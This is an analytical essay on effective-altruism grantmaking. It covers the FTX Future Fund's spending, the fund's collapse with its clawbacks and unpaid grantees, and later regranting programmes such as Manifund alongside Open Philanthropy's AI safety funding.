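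Theo Hawking's post in May used two invented students at an introductory course to illustrate a problem with how student groups recruited. Alice, who has met plenty of people with strange and urgent ideas, disputes some of the assumptions. The organisers thank her and carry on as if she had said nothing, so she is unimpressed. Bob is looking for direction, finds the arguments thrilling and cannot tell whether they are wrong. If the group measures its success by how many highly engaged members it produces, its organisers will spend their time on Bob, who may then become an organiser and look for more people like him.

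Money made this worse by letting groups grow quickly. Hawking observed that if EA doubled in size every year, half its members would always have been in it for less than a year. But much of what he disliked, such as organisers reading from scripts and logging conversations in a database, would have bothered Alice even in a group with no money. His evidence came from himself and four friends. James, of the Global Challenges Project, thanked Hawking for raising the issue and summarised the stronger version of his claim as being that recruitment might be selecting against the people EA most needed. The president of Columbia University's EA group later resigned with similar complaints, including that retreats can be manipulative and that paying student organisers may do harm.

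Harvard's EA group held an all-expenses-paid retreat that spring and asked how uncomfortable the spending had made people, on a scale of 1 to 10. The 18 survey respondents gave a mean of 3.1, and the most common answer was 1. They gave a mean of 8.3 when asked whether the retreat made them feel more like joining EA. One person rated their discomfort at 9 but also answered 9 to the second question, so they may have read the first scale backwards.

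The organiser who published the figures warned that people who accept a free trip are not a fair sample. Anyone repelled by the idea had probably stayed at home. The survey is decent evidence that the spending did not upset the people who came, but almost no evidence about students like Alice. Studying them would have required finding students who came to one meeting and never returned, preferably at some groups with generous budgets and some without.

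The last of the seven posts was by Marisa, who years earlier had asked people in EA what would make them leave. A couple had answered that EA's values might drift. This seemed odd to her then, because she thought only effectiveness and altruism defined the movement, and surely somebody would notice if either disappeared. By May 2022 she thought it was more complicated. A commenter replied that she was describing changes in strategy, and that core values like seeking the truth had not changed. But someone who joined to help the world's poorest people may not care whether the change is one of strategy or values when the movement's attention and money go elsewhere.

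### MacAskill's case against holding back

MacAskill began his answer by describing the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2013, when about a dozen people worked in the basement of an estate agent's office in Oxford. Lunch was always cheap baguettes and plain hummus, and starting salaries were £15,000 a year. The organisation could pay its staff only because he had lent it his life savings of £7,000. He missed those days, but argued that habits suited to a shortage of money could now do harm.

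MacAskill recommended "judicious ambition". He accepted that extravagance could repel morally serious people and that easy money could keep mediocre projects alive. But he thought people worry too little about good things that never happen, because an organisation that wastes a grant attracts more criticism than somebody who never founds one. He guessed that the Future Fund would give away $300 million in 2022, which would still have been $1.2 billion less than a year's return on Bankman-Fried's and Gary Wang's fortunes. By September, the fund had awarded only about half of the $300 million.

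He argued for fast, experimental giving with a calculation. Suppose a funder makes 100 grants of $100,000, for a total of $10 million. Ninety-nine achieve nothing, but one reveals a project that can absorb $100 million and do 20% more good per dollar than the funder's next-best option. Moving $100 million to that project gains the equivalent of $20 million, twice what the 100 grants cost. On these numbers, the funder would break even if only one grant in 200 succeeded like this.

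The calculation is sound, but the gain comes entirely from the second step. Someone has to find the one success among the 100 grants and still have $100 million to spend on it. The Future Fund took the first step by making many small grants, but it had no time for the second. A donor with secure money could take both steps if someone checked the results.

MacAskill's argument for spending on students is weaker. He wrote that a retreat costing $200 per person pays for itself if it has a one in 500,000 chance of inspiring somebody to donate $100 million over their lifetime. This is correct, but by the same reasoning a retreat with a one in 500,000 chance of putting off such a donor does $200 of damage, and nobody can measure either probability. MacAskill did say that excessive spending could backfire, but he believed the chance of inspiring a donor was far larger because, by his count, EA had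 raised more than $30 billion from about $200 million of spending, or $150 for every dollar.

Nearly all of that $30 billion was FTX wealth, with an estimated $24 billion belonging to Bankman-Fried and $5.9 billion to Wang. MacAskill thought that even someone who doubted EA could repeat that success should put the return much higher than $10 per dollar. He also warned that the available money could shrink a lot if FTX crashed. Still, the figure he led with lost most of its basis six months later.

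Several commenters under Rosenfeld's post accepted that time can be worth more than money but thought that people were applying the idea carelessly. Trevor Levin thought it sensible that a meeting of several organisers should not spend half an hour saving $10 on food, but he had seen people go from that to refusing to spend a few hours of one person's time to save thousands. Peter Wallich remembered somebody offering to pay about $140 of EA money for his taxis so that they could meet, when the meeting was only half an hour of set questions and worked fine over video. He compared it to drinking water, which is valuable but cheap from the tap. MacAskill's argument justifies funding more projects, but not paying more than necessary for any of them.

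### Prizes and public contests

Contests show outsiders how rich a movement has become because they announce the money first and invite everyone to compete for it, whereas most grants become visible only after they are made, if at all. Besides the $900,000 blog prize, the Future Fund announced the AI Worldview Prize, an essay contest about AI, in September 2022. Around the same time, Clearer Thinking, an organisation run by Spencer Greenberg, was choosing projects for its own regranting round, and people could bet on Manifold on which of the published proposals would win.

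Trevor Klee, who ran a small company called Highway Pharm, read the proposals and was appalled. He argued that FTX's spending was changing EA from a movement "where you expect to give money" into one where people expected to receive it. He asked why young people would choose to negotiate the price of mosquito nets for $40,000 when they could earn $500,000 for writing essays. He doubted that essays on an EA forum would influence the companies building advanced AI. He also thought money could slow good work down, as when a small team makes progress and attracts the attention of senior managers, who then overwhelm it with staff and procedures.

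One of the people running the prediction contest, who was also an investor in Klee's company, replied and admitted that he was extremely biased. He thought Clearer Thinking's applicants were more transparent than usual rather than worse, and that most funders received similar proposals but kept them private. The sums looked high partly because applicants ask for more than they expect to get. Clearer Thinking had also asked each applicant what they could do with just $30,000. Two of the applicants Klee had criticised had answered objections at length on Manifold, which he took as a sign that they cared about their projects.

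Klee was unmoved by this last point, since the applicants needed to persuade the people betting on them. He conceded that $50,000 to promote an app would be normal for a venture capitalist, but thought the same money would buy a lot of mosquito nets. Greenberg complained that Klee had misdescribed several projects and implied that people were grifters without taking the time to understand their work.

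The reply about transparency is partly persuasive. The Future Fund's staff had found many of the applications they received vague or shoehorned, but the public never saw those. Comparing one funder's published proposals with another's list of winners will always make the first look worse. But this only defends Clearer Thinking against the charge of being worse than other funders, and Klee's main complaint was about what so much money did to people's expectations. Publishing the proposals does not address that complaint, and may have raised expectations further by showing everyone how much others were asking for.

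The two men also disagreed about waste. The contest organiser said that a funder who never backs bad-looking projects is far too cautious, because a few great successes can make up for many failures. Klee accepted this for ambitious projects that fail honestly, but he thought the funder had made a real mistake if one project in 1,000 failed because a swindler ran it. A funder can only reduce the number of swindlers by spending more time on checks, and neither man said how much time would be worth it.

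After the collapse, a reader asked Klee about his post. Klee replied that FTX had been "spending money like they stole it" and that he stood by his criticism more than before. The fraud is a poor reason for greater confidence, because an essay prize would have had the same effect on young people's ambitions if Bankman-Fried had earned the money honestly.

The AI Worldview Prize could have provided better evidence. One commenter disagreed with Klee about its purpose, arguing that the leading AI companies would probably listen to a good solution to the alignment problem and that the hard part was finding one. If so, a contest should be judged by whether it produces new ideas, and readers could have compared the entries with what people were already writing without pay. But the Future Fund's team resigned within ten weeks of announcing the prize.

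## The collapse and its cost to grantees

In early November 2022, FTX's customers rushed to withdraw billions of dollars within days, as Blockworks' *The Madoff Playbook* recounts, and the exchange could not repay the rest of their money. Federal prosecutors accused Bankman-Fried of stealing billions from customers to cover losses at Alameda Research, his trading firm, according to Reuters' *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (2023). A jury later convicted him, and he was sentenced to 25 years in prison.

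FTX and its related companies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on Friday 11 November. The Future Fund's team had probably resigned the day before. In the statement that warned of unpaid grants, Beckstead and colleagues gave an email address and offered to answer questions as private individuals, since they no longer worked for the fund. The people who knew most about each grant could therefore no longer pay it or speak for the fund.

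### Promised, awarded and paid

The published totals for the Future Fund differ partly because they count different things. No particular applicant had a claim to the spending the fund publicly promised for 2022 or to the money it set aside for regrantors. An award was a decision to give a named recipient a certain sum, and it became a payment only when the money reached the recipient's account.

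The June total of $132 million and the September total of $160 million both count awards, but reporters did not always make this clear. Reuters wrote that the fund had "spent" the $132 million, while Fortune (2022) described the $160 million as "pledged". *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite*, by Elizabeth, a freelance researcher who had received two of the fund's grants, gives a later and higher figure of $190 million. That figure covers philanthropic giving by FTX as a whole, starting in 2021, before the Future Fund existed.

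Nobody seems to have published the total amount paid to grantees. The EA Forum entry gives a figure of $100 million without specifying whether grantees received that money. If they did, about $60 million of the September total was never paid.

The award lists are a poor guide to who received what. In June the fund listed about $14 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism and $2 million for Lightcone. But Effective Ventures, the legal home of the Centre and several other EA projects, received $26.8 million from FTX and its foundation in 2022, according to Effective Ventures' *EV updates*. Habryka, the head of Lightcone, wrote that it received about $4 million. Later awards and money from other parts of FTX probably explain most of the difference.

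### How a court can take back a grant

Grantees who had received their money still had to worry that the managers of FTX's bankruptcy estate might demand it back. The estate is a bankrupt company's remaining assets, which the managers collect under a court's supervision and share among its creditors. Most of FTX's creditors were customers who had lost their deposits.

Open Philanthropy's managing counsel described two kinds of clawback in *Thoughts on legal concerns surrounding the FTX situation* (2022). The more common kind, a preference claim, covers payments made in the 90 days before the filing, a period that for FTX began on about 11 August 2022. Because a company that knows it is failing may pay its favourite creditors and leave nothing for the others, the law lets the estate recover many of these payments and share the money out again, without proving that anyone meant to cheat.

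The counsel expected the estate to ask for such payments back. One commenter objected that lawyers had told them preference claims were "very unlikely" to apply to Future Fund grantees. Another commenter pointed out that both could be true because a demand letter costs very little to send. The estate could reasonably ask for the money even if it had only a small chance of winning it in court.

A fraudulent conveyance claim can reach back two years, which covers every payment the Future Fund made. The estate may try to show that the company moved money to keep it from creditors. It can also argue, without proving intent, that the company was already insolvent and received much less value than it gave. If an insolvent company spends $10,000 on a van, its creditors can sell the van, but if it gives the $10,000 to a charity, they have nothing to sell, however well the charity uses the money.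 One commenter suggested that FTX might have gained a better reputation from its grants, but it is hard to see how creditors could have used that.

These older claims are harder to prove and depend more on the details of each payment. The counsel thought they would mostly concern large or irregular payments. But a recipient who acted in good faith could still owe money, even after spending the whole grant as the donor asked. The customers had also done nothing wrong, and a commenter on Habryka's account noted that a charity got some use out of the money, while the victims got none.

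A 1998 US law protects some charitable gifts by individuals from clawback. Habryka thought it would have helped if Congress had extended this protection to gifts by companies and foundations. The commenter replied that the protection does not apply if the donor intended to defraud creditors, so it would not have helped grantees here. Shortening the two-year clawback period would not have helped much either, because FTX made all its transfers to Lightcone within about seven months. A very short period would also encourage the owners of a failing company to give its money to their favourite charities just before it collapsed.

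Grantees still waiting for money might qualify as creditors if they had a binding grant agreement, the counsel wrote, but it was unclear whether anything would be left for people who had not been FTX customers. An award announced on a website or in an informal email would presumably have supported an even weaker claim.

### Who repaid

On 5 February 2023, FTX's new managers asked everyone who had received money from the bankrupt companies to return it by the end of the month, and said they might sue those who refused. They did not mention the Future Fund. Mark Felger, a bankruptcy lawyer, told Reuters that about a dozen of the fund's grantees, with grants of $100,000 to $2 million, had contacted him. None had received a formal demand, and many planned to wait.

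Effective Ventures made the largest known repayment by an EA organisation. Its UK and US charities together paid the estate $26,786,503, which was all the money they had received from FTX in 2022. *Habryka's quick takes* quotes a UK Charity Commission report that puts the UK charity's share at about $4.2 million, which leaves about $22.5 million for the US charity. Effective Ventures said that all of the money it repaid came either from FTX or from donors who knew they were funding the settlement. Mintz, a law firm it hired to investigate, found no evidence that anyone at the organisation had known of the fraud.

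In the same announcement, Effective Ventures said it would turn the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours and its other projects into separate organisations over one to two years. Sharing a legal structure had made the projects easier to launch, but it also meant an FTX grant to one could cause problems for all of them.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety non-profit, decided to return its grant without waiting for a court. ARC wrote in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that the $1.25 million morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, regardless of the legal position. It called the decision easy in its own case because it had spent little of the money and other supporters were happy to replace it. By 2024 it had returned the grant, minus legal and administrative costs. In November 2022, Open Philanthropy had recommended a grant of $1.25 million to ARC over two years. The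 matching amount suggests that this grant was meant to replace FTX's, but Open Philanthropy described it only as general support.

Lightcone was in a much worse position. Habryka wrote that it had spent nearly all of its $4 million on LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and its Berkeley offices by the time FTX failed, and had no cash left by early 2023. It offered the estate about $700,000, or about 17.5 cents per dollar of grants, when it had roughly $900,000 in assets and cash. The estate refused without a counter-offer and in 2024 filed a complaint for about $5 million. The extra $1 million was a deposit FTX had made for Lightcone's property purchase. Habryka said Lightcone had never owned this money and had tried to help the estate collect it.

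The complaint lists six transfers between 3 March and 3 October 2022. Three of them fell within the last 90 days. Habryka did not answer some of the estate's messages in 2023 because every lawyer he interviewed advised him to wait, which he later thought was a mistake. He said Lightcone would fight the case. His account dates from early in the case and does not include the outcome.

In October 2023, the estate asked the court for permission to subpoena information from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation in San Francisco. FTX had transferred at least $6.5 million to the Center in 2022, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). Such a request is an early step and does not show that the Center owed anything.

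Other institutions seem to have preferred to repay without a fight:

- Stanford University pledged to return more than $5.5 million from the FTX Foundation and FTX companies, mostly for pandemic research, according to Blockworks' *Stanford University to return FTX donations worth $5.5M*.
- The University of Toronto prepared to return nearly $500,000, while two other Canadian universities would not tell reporters what they planned to do (The Logic's *U of T prepares to return FTX research grant of nearly US$500K* has the details).
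- ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, said it would return $1.6 million, as reported in PYMNTS's *Nonprofit Newsroom ProPublica to Return Grant From Bankman-Fried Foundation*. This money came from the Bankman-Fried brothers' family foundation, not the Future Fund.

Some individuals found it surprisingly hard to give money back. Elizabeth had received $33,000 in the summer of 2022 and had about a fifth of it left when FTX failed. She emailed the estate for months at the address it had provided for voluntary returns and got no reply. She did not want the stolen money to fund causes favored by the people who stole it, so she planned to give it to Feeding America, which supplies food banks, because FTX had never shown much interest in American poverty.

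The deadline for new US claims against grantees passed in November 2024, according to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, published in January 2025. By 2026, a US grantee was probably safe unless the estate had already filed a complaint or the grantee had signed an agreement to extend the deadline. Grantees elsewhere may have to wait longer. One commenter in New Zealand expected to remain technically at risk for six years, but doubted that the estate's lawyers would pursue a grant as small as theirs.

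The repayments matter more because FTX's customers did not recover everything they had lost. The estate's plan offered 98% of creditors at least 118% of their allowed claims, according to The Block's *Judge approves $12.7 billion settlement between FTX and CFTC*, but it valued their cryptocurrency at November 2022 prices. Elizabeth pointed out that bitcoin had since risen sixfold, so someone who had lost one bitcoin would get back enough to buy about a fifth of one.

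That plan also gave grantees a possible reason to settle differently. An anonymous grantee argued in *Organizations that return FTX funds* that anyone who returned a grant might then become a creditor and get the money back from the estate, which would make many repayments pointless. But the legal explanation came from a chatbot, and a commenter objected that a donor usually receives nothing of value for a donation. Organisations had good reason to ask a lawyer before relying on the idea.

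### People left without the money

Korbinian Kettnaker began a PhD in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge in October 2022. The Future Fund had awarded him $158,000 for his fees and living costs, and he expected the money before his first bill at the end of term, but it never came. He told Reuters that "this distant piece of world news and my life suddenly interlocked". His college gave him until 31 January to find other funding. He couldn't find any, so he asked to suspend his place for the rest of the academic year and left the next day.

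At least 20 researchers at universities such as Cornell, Princeton and Brown had grants of more than $100,000 each. Reuters calculated from the fund's announcements that university projects had received more than $13 million, though Kettnaker's case shows that announced grants were not always paid. One student in the United States told Reuters that, judging by the numbers in online groups, hundreds of university students had grants of $10,000 to $50,000. This seems too high for direct grants, because by June the fund had made only 119 grants of under $50,000, not all of them to students. The student may have been counting people who received FTX money through other organisations, such as the 111 Atlas fellows.

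People had also made decisions that were hard to reverse. Elizabeth knew a grantee who had quit her job and moved to another country because she assumed the funding would continue. Elizabeth thought this would have been unwise even with an honest donor, but she counted the cost of moving home and starting again as money already spent. She thought a grantee who had acted in good faith should not end up owing money.

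Employers had similar problems with salaries. One applicant for emergency funding asked whether to report only the money the Future Fund still owed, or also what the project had committed to spend, including staff pay. The two amounts could differ a lot, because an organisation that had hired three people for a two-year project owed them wages every month, whether or not the next instalment arrived. Some employers who had FTX money hesitated to pay staff with it, in case the estate demanded it back or it turned out to be stolen.

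The losses also spread to people who had never dealt with the Future Fund. It had given money to other grantmakers, including Longview, and anyone expecting a grant from one of them might lose it. Open Philanthropy invited people in this position to apply for help.

### What Open Philanthropy could replace

Open Philanthropy was the obvious place for grantees to turn, but it had also become poorer that year, largely because Meta's share price had fallen. Holden Karnofsky, one of its leaders, announced that it would pause most new longtermist commitments for about a month and raise its standard for future grants. With the Future Fund gone, it would have less money to spread across many more applications. It said it would still honour its existing commitments and consider urgent requests.

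Open Philanthropy's emergency call covered grantees who had not received their money, those who wanted to set money aside to return, and others affected by the collapse. Their work had to fall within biosecurity, AI risk or the growth of the longtermist community. Open Philanthropy asked applicants to attach their old proposals instead of writing new ones. It aimed to answer non-urgent applications within six weeks, but said difficult cases might take longer. It also warned that it might reject a sizeable fraction, because it would judge projects by its usual standard, which was now higher, with some allowance for the benefits of continuity.

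Readers disagreed about how strict it should be. One argued that a Future Fund grant did not prove that a project deserved another funder's money, and that weak projects should get perhaps three months' support to close down. Another pointed out that the people and ideas were the same as a week earlier and only the money had gone, so an extra dollar should now do unusually much good. He suggested asking the former Future Fund team which grants it was most enthusiastic about. This would have saved time, and the donor's fraud did not make the team's opinion of a biosecurity project less useful.

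Open Philanthropy eventually gave $753,162 to help individual grantees change careers, according to its record of the grants, last updated in March 2024. This would have paid for fewer than five awards the size of Kettnaker's. Open Philanthropy recorded its grants to organisations separately, so its total rescue funding was higher. It said other donors could add to the effort or, with the applicants' permission, receive applications, but it asked to hear only from people who could give at least six figures. The offer was therefore little use to an ordinary EA donor who wanted to help one student finish a degree.

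Protecting grantees from clawbacks was harder. A reader asked Open Philanthropy to guarantee that it would cover any clawbacks, which might have cost little if the estate rarely sued. Open Philanthropy replied that it did not expect to offer such a programme. Another reader explained one drawback by noting that a defendant with insurance is more worth suing than a poor philosophy student. A public guarantee from a foundation could similarly have encouraged the estate's lawyers to sue grantees.

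Habryka also asked Open Philanthropy in 2023 for money that Lightcone could use for a settlement, but it declined. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, Lightcone's other main supporter, gave barely enough to cover Lightcone's existing debts.

### What an honest bankruptcy would have cost

If FTX had been honest and had failed because cryptocurrency prices fell, Kettnaker would still have lost his funding, the woman who moved abroad would still have had to come home, and Open Philanthropy would have received the same rush of applications. Some clawbacks would also have been possible, because an honest company can give away money while insolvent. The unpaid grants are therefore mostly evidence about the risk of relying on a volatile fortune.

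The fraud changed the moral status of the grants. ARC faced a legal question about its $1.25 million grant, but returned the money because it believed it belonged to somebody else. It would have had much less reason to do so if an honest donor had earned the money and later gone bankrupt. The fraud also strengthened the estate's case for recovering older payments, and EA lost much of the public's trust, which no rescue fund could restore. Grantees could hardly have discovered the fraud on their own. Habryka had heard many warnings that Bankman-Fried was dishonest, and had passed some on, but he wrote under the resignation statement that nobody he talked to had expected fraud on this scale.

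Habryka had taken the money anyway, partly because it left other funders with more to spend elsewhere. But Lightcone chose a different funder for the loan to buy its property, because he did not want such a long relationship with FTX. This sensibly limited Lightcone's dependence on FTX and would also have helped in an ordinary bankruptcy, but it did not help with the $4 million in grants.

Having several donors protects a charity less if they all lose money at the same time. The fall in technology shares and the crash in cryptocurrency hit EA's two largest sources of money in the same year. A charity that got half its budget from Open Philanthropy and half from FTX could lose all its FTX money just as Open Philanthropy was raising its standards for grants. Even a small amount of money from an unrelated source would have helped more in November than its share of the budget suggested.

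Paying grants sooner would have prevented some of the harm. The Future Fund could approve a regrant in 72 hours, but a fast decision does little for a student whose fees are still unpaid months later. If the fund had paid Kettnaker in October, he could have covered his first bills, but the payment would have fallen within the 90-day period, and he might have had to choose between spending the money and keeping it for the estate. A payment in July would have been safer. For a course that starts on a fixed date, the fund should have sent at least the first year's money before the student enrolled, or told him plainly to keep looking for other support.

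Reserves would have helped grantees with both the missing payments and the clawbacks. Elizabeth could stop her FTX project as soon as the rumours started because she had savings and, as a freelancer, was used to losing clients. ARC similarly had reserves, so it could set aside its whole grant. But Lightcone had no reserves by early 2023, and it could not easily have raised them during the boom, when a charity asking for an extra year's funding might have looked too cautious.

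## Later programmes that gave quickly

After FTX collapsed, people in EA waited especially long for answers from the remaining funders. Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifold, experienced these delays himself and thought regranting could help. In 2023, Manifold's charitable arm, Manifund, started a regranting programme with about $2 million, mostly from an anonymous donor who liked the Future Fund's version.

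Manifund has come closest to repeating the Future Fund's regranting experiment, using other donors' money and on a far smaller scale. From 2023 to mid-2026, its regrantors gave $5.1 million to 201 projects, according to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*. The Future Fund's regrantors had awarded that much about every two and a half weeks.

### What Manifund copied and what it reversed

At launch, Manifund had 14 regrantors with budgets of $50,000 to $400,000. The donor chose those with the largest budgets, including Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of the Future Fund, and Manifund's staff chose the rest.

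The core of the method was the same as in 2022. One person could decide on a grant without a committee, and the staff checked mainly that it was legal, legitimate and in line with Manifund's mission. Regrantors who did well could also get more money. Manifund's *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)* records that it raised two budgets by $50,000 each within the first month.

Unlike the Future Fund, Manifund published every regrantor's name and reasons. It also let anyone post a project on its website and ask regrantors or the public for money, so people without connections could seek funding too. Manifund didn't pay its regrantors. In the comments under Manifund's announcement, Chen wrote that he suspected the Future Fund's payments to regrantors had created bad incentives and looked bad, and that he wasn't sure whether to pay by the grant, by the hour or by commission.

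Publishing the names soon caused an argument that outsiders could hardly have had about the Future Fund's private list. A commenter objected that Chen's wife, Rachel Weinberg, had $50,000 to give away despite being young and having no record as a grantmaker. Chen replied that Weinberg was building the website and needed to make real grants to find out what was wrong with it. Weinberg agreed that it looked bad and said she had been reluctant, but thought the experience had improved the site. Another commenter thought $10,000 would have been enough for that.

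In 2022, Jeff Kaufman worried that regrantors on a public list would receive too many requests. People posted 150 projects on Manifund in 2023, and its staff, equivalent to one and a half full-time workers, found screening them a constant chore. Regrantors mostly preferred to fund projects they had initiated themselves. This is mildly reassuring about listing regrantors publicly, but a $50,000 budget gives people much less reason to flatter its holder than the $1 million that the Future Fund set aside per regrantor.

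### Busy regrantors and expiring budgets

Manifund's review of its first year, on the EA Forum, compares regrantors with large and small budgets. The five with large budgets shared $1.4 million, initiated five grants and supported 15. The 11 with small budgets shared $400,000, initiated 11 grants and supported 41. The staff rated the large budgets 7 out of 10 and the small ones 8.

They thought the donor had chosen people with excellent judgement who were too busy to look for projects, and that $400,000 wasn't enough to change how those people spent their time. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, was the exception and made nine grants. The comparison is only suggestive, because the staff had picked the small regrantors and were partly rating their own choices. Still, it is a reason for caution about trying to spend more by giving famous researchers bigger budgets.

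Much of the large regrantors' money was still unspent about two weeks before the end of the year. Then three of them recommended so many grants at once that Manifund ran out of money and had to refuse two it would normally have approved. Manifund's staff doubted that the best opportunities had all appeared in December, and concluded that they should set up budgets differently. The Future Fund's budgets also expired, so its trial might have ended with a similar rush on a far larger scale.

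Manifund seems to have moved money quickly. In 2023 it expected most grants to take less than two weeks after the first conversation. Manifund (2025) claims it can get money into a grantee's bank account within a week of a recommendation when necessary, which is more useful to grantees than the Future Fund's 72-hour approvals. But Manifund doesn't report a typical time, so it is unclear how many grants were this fast.

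Aschenbrenner's largest regrant shows how quick funding can work without much initial investigation. Ethan Perez, an alignment researcher, told him that the projects he was supervising were short of computing power. A couple of days later, Aschenbrenner recommended a $200,000 grant. He gave another $200,000 two months afterwards, once he had seen some progress and learned that the projects still needed money. Splitting the grant limited how much he could lose by deciding quickly, though it required a second decision.

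### The 2025 round

For 2025, Manifund raised about $2.25 million and offered regrantors budgets of at least $100,000. They included Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research, and Joel Becker of METR, which tests what AI systems can do. Manifund looked for regrantors with good judgement, at least five hours a month to spend, and no easy access to other funders. It wanted them to make small grants to people they knew about but Open Philanthropy did not, because neither Manifund nor its donors wanted merely to save Open Philanthropy money.

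Manifund's public record lists 146 grants from April 2025 to June 2026, totalling $2.0 million. The average grant was about $14,000, compared with $185,000 for the Future Fund's regrants, and half were for about $6,000 or less. Eight projects together received $1.1 million. Forethought, which studies how to manage the arrival of superintelligent AI, received $365,000 from five regrantors.

The reasons published with the grants give some evidence of what other funders would have done. Lauren Mangla and Thomas Larsen, for example, both supported Lightcone partly because it had trouble getting money from the usual sources. Other grants suggest how much the results vary when 13 people decide separately. Regrantors paid for conference travel, part of a feature film about people gradually losing control to AI, videos about free speech in Britain, and a pilot experiment on reducing the need for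 sleep.

Manifund wants to raise between $2 million and $5 million for 2026. Its *Who we'd like as regrantors* (2026) is a wish list that includes Aschenbrenner and Avital Balwit, another former member of the Future Fund's team, though not everyone on it has agreed. The programme's reach still depends mainly on how much it can raise, so it provides good evidence about delegating small budgets but very little about what happens when a funder has more money than it can easily use.

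### Manifund's successes and misfits

Manifund's staff have looked back at their grants more than once, always informally. In *What makes a good "regrant"?*, Richardson (2025) picked three grants he liked and three he thought were poor fits for regranting. He had just joined Manifund and described his views as low-confidence.

| Grantee | Regrants | Richardson's view |
|---|---|---|
| Timaeus, a research group on how structure forms in neural networks | $143,200 | Its first funding, which let it start months sooner |
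| ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast | $37,000 | Helped a part-time project that covered DeepSeek early |
| A 2024 overview of AI safety research | $9,000 | Got it started and attracted other donors |
| Epoch AI, for a new benchmark | $200,000 | Confidential, and might speed up AI development |
| AI Frontiers, a publication on AI safety | $250,000 | The regrantor was funding his own organisation's project |
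| SaferAI, a French organisation working on AI risk management | $100,000 | Might be growing too fast for its leaders |

The three misfits totalled $550,000, almost three times as much as the three favourites. Chen noticed that the misfits tended to be large grants from a single, very busy regrantor to an already well-funded organisation. He added that none of these features was always bad, and that the grantees might well deserve the money.

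Two regrantors disagreed with Richardson. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, pointed out that AI Frontiers was only a couple of weeks old. Adam Gleave said SaferAI was one of very few effective AI policy groups in the EU and couldn't take Open Philanthropy's money. Gleave's second point is strong, because a regrant is more likely to make a difference when the largest funder is unavailable, even if the organisation is growing too fast.

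Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026), a fundraising post, gives a more flattering selection of grants. Its author asked Claude to rank the regrants in hindsight and used six of the top eight as examples. The most striking is a $7,200 grant for Rob Long to spend five weeks researching AI consciousness instead of applying for jobs. A year later he founded Eleos AI, which has since raised more than $2 million and assessed the welfare of an Anthropic model. The list also includes $190,000 from Hendrycks for a dataset of questions about hazardous knowledge, which is now a standard benchmark. A big grant from one busy person can therefore turn out well.

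The most ambitious claim is about Timaeus, which announced in June 2026 that it was merging into Resolution, a new organisation to which Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) gave $160 million. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) credits Timaeus with 20% of that money, or $32 million, and divides this by the roughly $600,000 that Timaeus raised in 2023 to get a 53-fold return. If the regrantors had been investors, their $143,000 would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the whole $5.2 million regranting budget to date.

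This calculation measures what a later funder was willing to pay, not what the research achieved. It also depends on a guess about Timaeus's share of the credit. Richardson thought Timaeus would probably have got its next grants anyway, although its founder, Jesse Hoogland, was fairly sure that Manifund's public support had helped. If there was a one in ten chance that Timaeus would have failed without the regrants, they would be credited with a tenth of $32 million, or $3.2 million, which is less than the budget. Starting several months earlier was also worth something, but probably much less than the whole organisation.

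### Open Philanthropy's call for proposals

Open Philanthropy tried a much larger open call in 2025. *A Call for AI Safety Research* offered about $40 million over five months, twice what the Future Fund had given to AI by June 2022. More was available if the applications were good enough. The money could pay for anything from access to AI models to a new research organisation. Open Philanthropy described the call as partly an experiment to learn how much demand there was for AI safety research funding.

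Applicants started with a 300-word expression of interest, and the staff aimed to reply within two weeks. That target covered only the first step, whereas the Future Fund had tried to make final decisions in 14 days. The two-step design fits the Future Fund's experience in 2022, when reviewers sorted most applications on the first reading. If 300 words take an hour to write, 1,600 unsuccessful applicants spend 1,600 hours in total, a tenth of the rough guess for the Future Fund's call. The short first step also leaves reviewers more time for the proposals that might succeed.

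The call also listed 21 areas of technical research, which gave applicants a clearer idea of what the funder wanted than they had in 2022. This should reduce the number of irrelevant proposals, although researchers could still relabel old projects to fit. But Open Philanthropy encouraged people to apply even if they were unsure about the fit, so any acceptance rate would be a poor measure of its standards.

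These plans show how Open Philanthropy tried to solve the Future Fund's problems, but not whether it succeeded. The most useful figures for judging the call would be how long successful applicants waited from the first form to the first payment, and how many had other offers. An evaluator would also need to look at the research itself, which often takes more than a year to produce results.

### Giving more without regrantors

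Coefficient Giving has since increased its spending far beyond the size of that call. It reports in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August alone it committed $352 million, over two and a half times what the Future Fund had awarded to all causes by June 2022. It says it has also been making decisions faster.

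The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) reports that Longview, the grantmaker that the Future Fund supported, directed more than $60 million in 2025, more than double its 2024 total.

Manifund argues that foundations are hard to expand because they have to hire, train and manage professional grantmakers, and that handing out more regranting budgets is easier. But Coefficient Giving is on course to nearly triple its commitments in a year, while Manifund has stayed at about $2 million a round. Donations have limited Manifund, though, so its slow growth doesn't prove that regranting can't expand. And Coefficient Giving can commit a lot of money through a few decisions, as it did with Resolution's $160 million and as the Future Fund did with its staff-led grants.

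Manifund's better argument is that the first $100,000 granted by each of many people will do more good than the last $100,000 granted by a professional. This seems plausible, since most experts know of one or two good projects that a foundation has missed. But it supports giving many people small budgets. A regrantor with $1 million, as in the Future Fund's plan, would soon run out of those first ideas and, like the professional, have to fund weaker ones.

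### The programmes side by side

A dash in the table marks a figure that does not apply or that a funder could not have known when it announced its plans.

| Programme | Money | Applicants | Share funded | Time to decision | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future Fund open call, 2022 | $27 million | over 1,700 | 4% | about 88% within 14 days | Staff report after three months |
| Future Fund regranting, to June 2022 | $31 million | – | – | usually 72 hours for approval | Same staff report |
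| Manifund, 2023 | about $2 million | 150 public proposals | at most 36% | under two weeks expected | Staff reviews in 2023, 2025 and 2026 |
| Manifund, 2025 round | $2 million | – | – | under a week to payment if urgent | List of all grants |
| Open Philanthropy call, 2025 | about $40 million planned | – | – | two weeks for first reply, as a target | – |

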